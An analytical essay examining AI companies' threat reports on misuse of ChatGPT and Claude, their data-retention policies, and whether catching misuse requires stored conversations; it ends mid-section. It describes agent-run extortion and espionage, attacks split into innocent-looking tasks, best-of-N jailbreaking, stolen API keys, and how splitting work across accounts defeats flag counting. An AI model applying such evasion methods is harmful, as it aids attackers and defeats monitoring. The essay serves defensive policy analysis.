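# AI companies' threat reports and the security case against unlogged AI use

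## The reports, the logs behind them and the argument they support

An AI company's threat report is a published account of misuse of its models that the company found and stopped. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published such reports since February 2024, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, since March 2025. The users they describe, called "threat actors" in the security field, include government spies, criminal hackers, scam centres and professional covert propagandists. Company investigators caught many of them by examining their prompts and the models' answers.

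The threat reports bear on an argument about privacy because their investigators work from records. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and it is unlogged if the provider keeps no readable record of the prompt or the answer afterward. Some business customers want this. But it would leave those investigators with nothing to work from, so each case in a threat report can also serve as an example of misuse that an unlogged service might have let through.

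### Two series of reports

The first was OpenAI's short notice *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), dated 14 February. Working with Microsoft's threat intelligence staff, OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to the governments of China (two groups), Iran, North Korea and Russia (one each). The groups had mostly looked up public information, translated texts and searched for errors in code, and OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited help. In May, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), on attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identities. It published an update on both subjects in October.

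In 2025 OpenAI expanded the notices into collections of cases, published in February, June and October. The introduction to the February collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish such reports. The October collection, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025), counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since the first notice.

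OpenAI's reports have since come to cover fewer operations each. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) still covered seven operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covered two clusters of accounts, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covered one campaign. The latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one.

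Anthropic has published four reports, in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The most recent, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers more kinds of misuse than OpenAI's recent reports. Besides hacking, covert propaganda, fraud and the surveillance of dissidents, it includes work on biological and conventional weapons, as well as distillation (training a rival model on another model's outputs). The threat actors used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more capable Fable and Mythos classes appear in only one case, which involved distillation.

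In-house investigators write both series, so each company is reporting on its own customers from its own records. OpenAI's events page *AI Safety in the Real World* lists Ben Nimmo as the company's principal investigator, and he is one of seven people named on the October 2025 collection. The June and August 2026 reports carry only the company's name. Anthropic credits its Threat Intelligence team.

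An OpenAI case study usually has four parts. "Actor" identifies who ran the accounts, as far as investigators could tell; "behavior" describes how they worked; "completions" describes what the model produced for them; and "impact" assesses the results. For influence operations, OpenAI often grades impact on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spread beyond the accounts that started it. Anthropic gives many of its hacking cases a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". It also tries to estimate what it calls uplift, meaning how much more harm the actor did with AI than it could have done without it, judged by speed, scale and depth.

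After a finding, the company almost always bans the accounts, uses what it learned to adjust its safeguards, and passes information to others. OpenAI often sends industry partners "indicators", technical traces by which another company might recognise the same people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) argued for sharing information in both directions along the chain that runs from hosting companies and software developers to social media platforms. Anthropic also shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

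### What a provider can see

Everyone in these reports used a hosted model, meaning one that runs on computers the provider or its cloud partner controls. The provider therefore handles every prompt, attached file and answer, and investigators rely heavily on this content. For its June 2026 report, OpenAI drew on prompts in Simplified Chinese and on a document the operators had written and uploaded to ChatGPT, which set out how to build social media accounts that would escape detection. The Iranian operators in the October 2026 report used ChatGPT to draft their internal reports, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI wrote of one scam network, "Our primary source of evidence is the scammers’ own inputs."

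The case studies also include metadata, which covers the facts about use other than content, such as the account, the payment method, the network address, and the time and volume of requests. OpenAI noted in October 2025 that a group of Korean-language accounts were active in narrow windows that fitted East Asian time zones. In another case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

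A provider can also create its own records with classifiers, automated systems that score a request or an answer for signs of misuse. A score is far smaller than the text it is based on and reveals far less, and a company can keep it after deleting the text. OpenAI says in its developer guide that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses along with the classifiers' outputs.

The October 2025 report explains why investigators want a record of past interactions. Much of what threat actors ask for falls into what OpenAI calls a gray zone, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. Any one of these requests could come from an honest user. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many interactions, which requires keeping some information from earlier ones. Whether that information has to include the text itself is disputed.

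### How long the companies keep it

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their default retention periods. OpenAI lists its periods for consumers in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, and its periods for businesses in its developer guide and on its enterprise privacy page. Anthropic lists its periods in *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses. Many business customers connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which has its own rules.

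| Service | Default for prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal obligations |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes | Ordinary rules apply if the user saves the chat |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu | The customer sets the period | – |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to protect the service or others from harm |
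| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7; de-identified data up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| Claude for Work and Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |

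The two companies' policies are similar for ordinary use but differ for suspected misuse. Anthropic gives figures, while OpenAI describes its exception in general terms and gives no outer limit.

Anthropic's statements about how long it keeps API data do not quite agree. *API and data retention*, its page for developers, states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. That is hard to reconcile with a rule of deletion within 30 days. The 30-day figure is probably the better guide to what an ordinary API customer gets, because the same page labels 30-day retention the "standard" setting. Also, when Anthropic told customers how to meet the 30-day requirement for the most capable models, only organisations that had been using Claude without retention needed to change anything.

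Those organisations have zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement for business customers, who must apply for it and be approved by the provider. Under ZDR, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses once it has returned the answer. Consumer plans are not eligible. OpenAI offers two options. The first, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs, but some features may still store it, for instance to let a program pick up an earlier conversation. The second, ZDR, also switches off that storage in the main text services, though certain other features still store data.

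Both companies make exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material as they arrive, and if a classifier detects a possible match, the company keeps the image for human review even under ZDR. It may also, on written notice, withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models where that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic's exception is broader. The company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under ZDR, and it keeps the classifier results in all cases to enforce its usage rules.

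### Five meanings of "private"

Providers and customers use "private" to mean at least five different things, and the case against unlogged use applies to only some of them.

The weakest protection is a promise not to train future models on the data. Both companies make this promise to API customers by default, and consumers can get it by changing a setting. It doesn't prevent logging. For example, a temporary chat in ChatGPT is not used for training, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for 30 days.

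A second promise, which ZDR offers, is that the provider keeps nothing after processing unless one of the exceptions applies. During processing, the provider's machines still handle the text in readable form and can run a classifier over it.

A provider can also keep content but close it to its staff. Under one OpenAI arrangement, customer content is stored in encrypted logs on infrastructure that the company manages, automated systems check it for misuse, and no employee reviews it unless the law requires it. This may be enough for a customer worried about curious employees, but it does little for one who worries that the record exists at all.

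Processing that the provider technically cannot read offers even stronger protection. Confidential computing aims to achieve this by running the model inside hardware designed to keep the machine's operator from seeing the data, and it gives outsiders a way to check which code is running. The customer then relies more on the design of the hardware and software than on the company's promises.

Finally, a user can download a model that its developer has released and run it on their own machine. No provider is involved, so none can log the use. Threat actors know about this option too. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described operations that relied on locally deployed models.

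A provider that keeps data out of training or closes its logs to staff still has a readable record, so neither practice makes AI use unlogged. Use under zero data retention (ZDR) is unlogged unless the request triggers an exception. Use is also unlogged when the provider cannot read the data it processes, or when the model runs on the user's own machine, although a rule about what a provider's service should offer would not cover the latter.

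### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case that readers might draw from the threat reports runs as follows.

1. Serious threat actors use hosted models.
2. Companies find and stop them by examining usage data.
3. Nothing less intrusive than stored content would do.
4. The harm averted outweighs the cost of storing everyone's conversations.

Therefore providers should not offer unlogged inference.

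The first two premises are factual claims, and the threat reports are direct evidence for them. The third requires more than the reports can show. "Usage data" in the second premise includes metadata and classifier scores as well as text, so the argument can establish a need for stored text only by ruling out the alternatives, which are metadata alone, classifiers that run while the request is still in memory, and outside tips like those Microsoft supplied in 2024. A threat report describes how investigators caught someone with the records they had, and it can suggest but not demonstrate how they would have done with fewer. The fourth premise weighs the harm from misuse against the harm from storage, and the reports describe only harm from misuse.

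The conclusion also covers every user. Someone could accept that storing content is worth the drawbacks for the most capable models, or for customers the provider knows little about, and still reject it as a rule for everyone. The general conclusion requires all four premises to hold without qualification.

Neither company has put the argument this way. It is a reconstruction, and both companies act against its conclusion by offering ZDR to customers they approve. They also give different reasons for publishing their reports. Anthropic cites a responsibility to disclose misuse and says it wants to help other developers recognise the same patterns on their own platforms. OpenAI says it wants to help industry, governments and the public spot foreign influence campaigns. Both restrict unlogged use only in certain cases. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a given customer on given models, while Anthropic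 requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models and leaves ZDR available for the rest.

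## What the reports show and what they leave out

The argument's first two premises are that serious threat actors use hosted models and that companies find and stop them by examining usage data. Five cases published between August 2025 and September 2026 support the first premise well. The second is harder to judge because the companies reveal much more about working out what an actor is doing than about finding the actor or stopping it.

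### Two attacks run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) leads with the case of a criminal who used Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands and act on the results, to steal data and extort money. In about a month the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and copied files. It then analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

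Anthropic's account relies on the text of the criminal's exchanges with Claude Code, including the standing instructions, which contained a cover story about authorised security testing, and the ransom notes that the model wrote. The company published simulated versions of these texts, so outsiders cannot examine the originals. Anthropic does not say how it found the criminal. It banned the accounts and sent technical indicators to partners, but the criminal had already taken data from several victims. Anthropic began building a classifier for this kind of activity only afterwards.

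Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published three months later, describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators had built software that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

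This is the only one of the five cases in which Anthropic gives some idea of what led to detection, and it does so only briefly, citing "the sustained nature of the attack". Its investigators then used content to see what the group was asking for, and request rates and volumes to see how much of the work was automated. Metadata also helped to identify the group. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, usage logs showed the hackers mostly working from nine to six, with weekends off and no apparent activity on a Chinese holiday. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, also cited their infrastructure and choice of targets, and said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

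Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. The spying may have continued after the bans, because Anthropic saw signs that the group had already handed its access to some victims' networks to other teams.

Security researchers complained that they could check very little of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators that defenders could use to check their networks. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited the company for coming forward but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often humans had stepped in. A specialist quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* asked which tools the hackers had used and what they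 had taken. Anthropic also corrected its online summary a day after publication. The summary had said the attack made thousands of requests per second, when at its peak it made thousands in total, often several per second.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. That answers the charge that defenders got nothing, but it doesn't help the public judge the case. Anthropic has since become more open, publishing indicators for several hacking cases in September 2026.

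### A policeman's paperwork

The strongest example of what content can reveal comes from OpenAI's February 2026 report. The company banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, who mainly used it to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns to discredit and silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party. In mid-October 2025 the user also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

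The status reports mentioned 300 operators in a single province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of social media accounts and more than 100 tactics. In one episode, operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements broke the law. Sean Lyngaas wrote in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the official had used ChatGPT "like a diary". Metadata would have shown an account exchanging text with a chatbot, perhaps from a suspicious location, but not the immigration ruse or the size of the workforce.

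OpenAI checked the user's claims against public sources. A rare hashtag named in the Takaichi report had appeared on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October. The user also described a fake obituary and gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. OpenAI could not confirm many of the other claims, especially those about offline events. Officials may also exaggerate their achievements in reports to their superiors, so the figures for staff and accounts are best treated as the user's own claims.

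OpenAI does not say how it found the account. Banning the account probably did little to interrupt the campaigns, because the posts OpenAI traced did not appear to come from its models and the operators were also using models on their own machines. The Takaichi campaign had reached almost nobody, and its YouTube videos had been viewed four times at most. The main benefit of finding the account was what OpenAI learned from it. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

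### A Russian campaign that Microsoft also saw

The spies Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 ministries, embassies, think tanks, defence companies and other organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also compromised companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to direct travellers to malware. The group used AI throughout, from compiling lists of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and had automated workflows that rebuilt its malware when security products detected it.

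Anthropic evidently relied heavily on content, since it describes the group's planning, its workflows and the commands Claude ran on victims' systems. It does not say how it found the group. It says it disrupted the activity, as it does for every case in the September 2026 report, but it does not say which thefts it prevented.

This case has better outside support than the others. Microsoft (2026) described the same hotel attacks in July, before Anthropic's report came out, and had been observing them since early May. It attributed them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic says its own attribution is consistent with public reporting that makes the same connection. Some details also match. Anthropic lists "CloudSyncSvc" among the group's malware, and Microsoft found an implant disguised as a "Cloud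 Sync Service".

Microsoft also observed the group using AI for a significant portion of its operations. Its own evidence included malware with consistent, descriptive code comments, which suggested that a model might have helped write it. However, Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so its findings about AI use may not be fully independent. The evidence for the hotel attacks themselves is stronger, because the security firm ReliaQuest had reported part of the activity a week earlier.

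### The victim's key

Anthropic's September 2026 report also covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. They also reached the data of about 200 customers of another company, which supplied software to businesses.

During several break-ins the criminals also stole API keys, the codes an AI provider uses to identify a customer's software and bill the customer. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In a separate case, a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys.

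A stolen key saves the thief money and provides what Anthropic calls "cover", because the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner, an innocent business whose name and payment details are on the account. A sudden change in volume or network address might still reveal the theft, but the prompts and answers show directly what the key is being used for. This is a problem for any policy that offers unlogged inference to approved customers. If someone stole the key of a customer with zero data retention, the thief's prompts and answers would not be retained either, although Anthropic could still keep whatever its classifiers flagged.

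Anthropic banned accounts linked to the affiliates and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. It does not say how it identified the criminals or what ended their use of the key. Any records Anthropic had did not prevent three weeks of misuse.

### Finding and understanding

These cases leave little doubt that some capable spies and organised criminals use hosted models. They also show that content helps investigators understand an operation once they have an account to examine. There is much less evidence that companies find such accounts through stored content. In four of the five cases the company does not say what first alerted it, and in GTG-1002 the trigger may have been an automated system, an unusual volume of requests or both.

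Other cases in the same reports began with information from outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Public reporting led it to many Claude accounts that North Korean workers were using to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences, and it then found more by exchanging intelligence with other organisations. The companies have a good reason for keeping quiet about their methods, since a list of triggers would help the next attacker, but readers therefore have to take much of the second premise on trust.

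### The 832 banned accounts

Case studies describe a few unusual actors. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader group: 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators identified the accounts. The researchers selected these 832 from a larger set of banned accounts because enough was known about each to classify what its user had done.

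The researchers summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques in each summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations. Four in five users misused Claude Code. About 69% of users sought help developing tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

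The team also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues conclude that more hackers are using AI and that their activity is becoming more dangerous. The percentages are relevant only to the claim about danger, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

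The scores add together ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score fairly high without a known victim. The researchers designed the scores this way to pick up dangerous work before anyone was harmed. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk users used about as many techniques. Unlike them, it had linked its techniques into a largely automated attack.

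The way the study selected accounts matters most for the argument about logging. It included an account only if Anthropic knew a good deal about what the user had done, which favours accounts with detailed records. Misuse that left no such record could not appear, so the study cannot show how much of it there is. It also does not report how many of the 832 accounts Anthropic first noticed through stored text. The telecoms company Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied the analysis, so this is not independent confirmation.

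### Objections and replies

Both companies can report only the misuse they catch, and Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a Chinese state group that wanted to automate its hacking to build something in-house. She suspected that GTG-1002 had wanted to be seen. If she is right, the reports may over-represent people who are careless or looking for attention. They may also describe only part of an operation, since OpenAI increasingly finds actors using several companies' models. The best reply is that the first premise requires only that some serious actors use hosted models, and the ones who were caught establish that. The cases don't show how common misuse is or what share of it logging catches.

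A harder problem for the second premise is that neither company's reports compare logged with unlogged use. Such a comparison would be difficult, because a provider that keeps no record of an attack may never learn that it happened. GTG-1002 offers some indirect evidence, because its individual tasks looked harmless and a system that judged each request separately could easily have missed the attack. The companies could provide better evidence, without revealing their exact triggers, by publishing how many investigations began with an automated alert, a search of stored text or a tip from outside.

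The case studies also contain little about innocent users who come under suspicion. The closest public figures are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Its January edition reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but that is not a false-alarm rate, because most banned users did not appeal. Many were perhaps operating fake accounts, but others may have been innocent and not bothered to appeal. The bans also cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic does not give the total number of users with them. The figures do show that the company makes mistakes and corrects some of them.

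Prevented harm is even harder to measure. A ban blocks one route to one model, and in several of these cases it came after the theft. The companies can make a better case for early intervention against covert propaganda, because operators often use AI to prepare material before they publish it. Anthropic says it stopped several such operations before they could build an audience. One French advertising agency had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with little sign of genuine readers. But many influence campaigns fail without intervention by an AI company, as the one against Takaichi did, so a small audience is weak evidence that a ban worked.

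The companies have an interest in how these reports are received. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models of its own, so he had an interest in the matter too. In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, the research firm Forrester accepts that the reports are partly marketing, meant to persuade businesses that the companies can detect and stop abuse, but argues that only model providers have this view of attackers' activity.

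Outside evidence, including Microsoft's work on the hotel attacks, supports some of what the companies report. The FBI has warned the public about a scam involving fake law firms that OpenAI also described. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models in the same week that Anthropic made similar accusations. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity concluded that another suspected Chinese group was using language models, based on the tempo, variety and odd mistakes of its hacking campaigns. This evidence makes the general picture of misuse more credible, but it does not confirm how OpenAI or Anthropic found the accounts, or whether they needed stored conversations to do it.

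## Whether catching misuse requires stored conversations

The argument's third premise is that nothing less intrusive than storing conversations would catch misuse. Anthropic came close to asserting this in June 2026, when it made 30 days' storage a condition of using its strongest models. By the end of November, both companies offered systems meant to find the same misuse without the companies themselves holding customers' conversations.

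### The 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applied first to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic calls these "covered models" and has since added the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both. According to its public safety roadmap, Anthropic had finished an internal report in March on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the retention rule exists because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also stretch over many sessions.

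OpenAI also accepts that misuse can be spread across conversations. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) highlights a real case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, in which an AI agent attacking roughly 50 organisations handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

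Under the rule, Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data stays in the cloud provider's environment.

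Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to switch on storage in each workspace where they wanted the new models. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

Anthropic's September report is the first since the rule began. Only one of its cases, about illicit copying, involves models the rule covers, and approved customers could still use the other misused models with ZDR. Perhaps the safeguards on the stronger models worked. Fable has extra protections against hacking and biological misuse, and the prospect of stored conversations may have deterred some attackers. Or perhaps Anthropic aimed the rule at a danger that had not yet appeared, while exempting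 the models that spies and criminals were using. Anthropic called its approach "conservative", and a precaution can be reasonable without a record of past harm.

The report cannot settle the matter. It covers activity up to August, when Fable had been available for less than three months. Also, Anthropic was already storing the conversations of consumers and ordinary API customers, so the rule could make a difference only among organisations that would otherwise have had ZDR.

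Anthropic expected to lose customers over the rule. In an August risk report, it said the requirement was essential but posed real risks to the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. On 1 September, it announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

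Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR until EFS was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this arrangement to customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic may withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Otherwise, the 30-day rule remains the default.

This partial reversal weakens the claim that storage was essential. From September, Anthropic was willing to let some companies use its strongest generally available model without stored conversations or the new monitoring. Classifiers still checked their requests as they arrived, and Anthropic decided which companies were eligible. It evidently thought these protections would be enough for a few months, at least with customers it had vetted.

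### What stored flags can do

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that it is not enough to analyse each interaction separately "and then instantaneously discard the data". This argument leaves out a middle course, in which the provider discards the text but keeps the classifier's result.

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier flags 20% of requests from malicious accounts and 1% of requests from innocent ones. If the provider judges each account on a single request, it will flag about 20 malicious accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, which is too many for any team to investigate.

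Now suppose the provider counts flags over 50 requests from each account and acts only on accounts with at least eight. A malicious account will average ten flags and an innocent one half a flag. The chance of reaching eight is about 81% for a malicious account and about 4 in 100 million for an innocent one, so the provider would catch about 81 of the 100 malicious accounts and, on average, raise fewer than one false alarm among the 10 million.

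The classifier is as crude as before, and the improvement comes entirely from storing its results. The provider must store a yes or no for each request and the account it came from, but it doesn't need to keep the conversations. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so a provider can count flags and still keep a promise to store no prompts or answers.

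The calculation assumes that flags are independent, meaning that one flag on an account does not make another more likely. This does not hold for all real users. A professional security tester may ask about break-ins all day, and a classifier could flag those requests as often as a criminal's. If 1,000 of the innocent accounts belonged to such testers, about 810 of them would reach eight flags, ten times the number of criminals caught. Someone would then need more than the flags to tell the two groups apart.

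Flags also fail when an attacker splits the work across accounts. If fifty requests are spread evenly over ten accounts, no account can reach eight flags. Shared payment details or network addresses might link the accounts, but a careful attacker can vary both. The conversation text may still link them if the same victim or piece of malware appears in several accounts. Text also matters when every step looks innocent, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, because a classifier may then flag nothing.

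A provider that keeps only classifier scores also cannot recheck old conversations when investigators learn something new. Suppose a security company reports that a group disguises its malware under a particular file name. A provider with 30 days of stored conversations can search them for that name and find users it had overlooked. Without the text, it would have only the scores from a classifier that was not set up to look for the name. Stored conversations help only until the provider deletes them, so a patient attacker can benefit from a 30-day limit too.

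Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. He said the companies disagree about how much raw content they need beyond the signals they keep. The example suggests that they may need none to catch repeated, recognisable misuse. To catch scattered or disguised misuse, someone probably has to keep some readable text for a while, but it need not be the provider.

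### Two systems that leave the text with the customer

PSP and EFS both let software examine multiple conversations together while keeping them from the provider's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how PSP does this. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the customer's prompts and the model's answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store them on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

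OpenAI's automated systems then analyze related interactions together for patterns of misuse. If they find one, OpenAI receives a safety signal that gives the category and severity of the suspected activity but not the text. It can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. The customer can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content to appeal or to help with an investigation. OpenAI's existing exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse still applies.

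OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer guide now refers to one. According to the guide, when OpenAI uses its right to withdraw ZDR from a customer, that customer's content goes into the encrypted logs that OpenAI closes to its staff, under an arrangement called Private Retention. For at least some services, these logs may hold flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated checks.

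Under Safety Retention, a stricter arrangement for severe risks, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff can read it. OpenAI evidently expects that a category and a severity rating will sometimes not be enough. That supports the third premise, but only for customers about whom OpenAI already has a serious concern.

Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, many in regulated industries, and launched a public beta in November. Prompts and answers go to the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic calls these records "Sealed Safety Data" in its documentation, where "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. Under the older form of ZDR, Anthropic did not require a copy to be stored anywhere.

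Automated systems scan a rolling window of the customer's traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. They can also detect an AI agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for instance by breaking into an internal database. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs these checks and the data stays within the provider's environment.

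When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which Pogorelec reported contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can retrieve it from the customer's storage or through an API, then examine the conversations. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the content. The September announcement listed storage in the customer's cloud, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a customer had to choose all three to get the full protection.

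Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so it is too early to conclude that PSP or EFS catches as much misuse as Anthropic's reviewers could with 30 days of logs. But both companies consider it feasible to look for patterns across requests without keeping conversations that their own staff can read.

### Checking what the software does

In either system, software must decrypt and read conversations, so the customer needs some assurance that the software sends out only a label.

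Confidential computing could provide part of that assurance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how this technique would protect a model while it answers requests, and monitoring software could use it too. The processor sets aside an area of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read. As the software loads, the hardware computes a kind of fingerprint of it and signs a document certifying that fingerprint. A key server releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches approved code. The software can then read the conversations inside the protected area and send out a safety signal.

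The signed document shows which program is running but not whether the program is trustworthy. Someone still has to inspect the code to confirm that it does not copy the text elsewhere. A customer who cannot inspect the code has to trust the company that wrote it. The customer must also trust that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key, because a thief could use it to forge the document.

Opening a misuse detector's code to inspection may show people how to avoid it. An independent auditor could examine the code instead, but neither company had published such an audit by early September.

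Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and related methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access to users' data. The paper also lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because any change to a classifier changes its fingerprint, and someone must approve the new version before it can read anything. A provider fighting a new attack will want to update its classifier quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention confidential computing when they announced PSP and EFS, so the announcements alone don't show that either system has these protections.

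### When the customer is the reviewer

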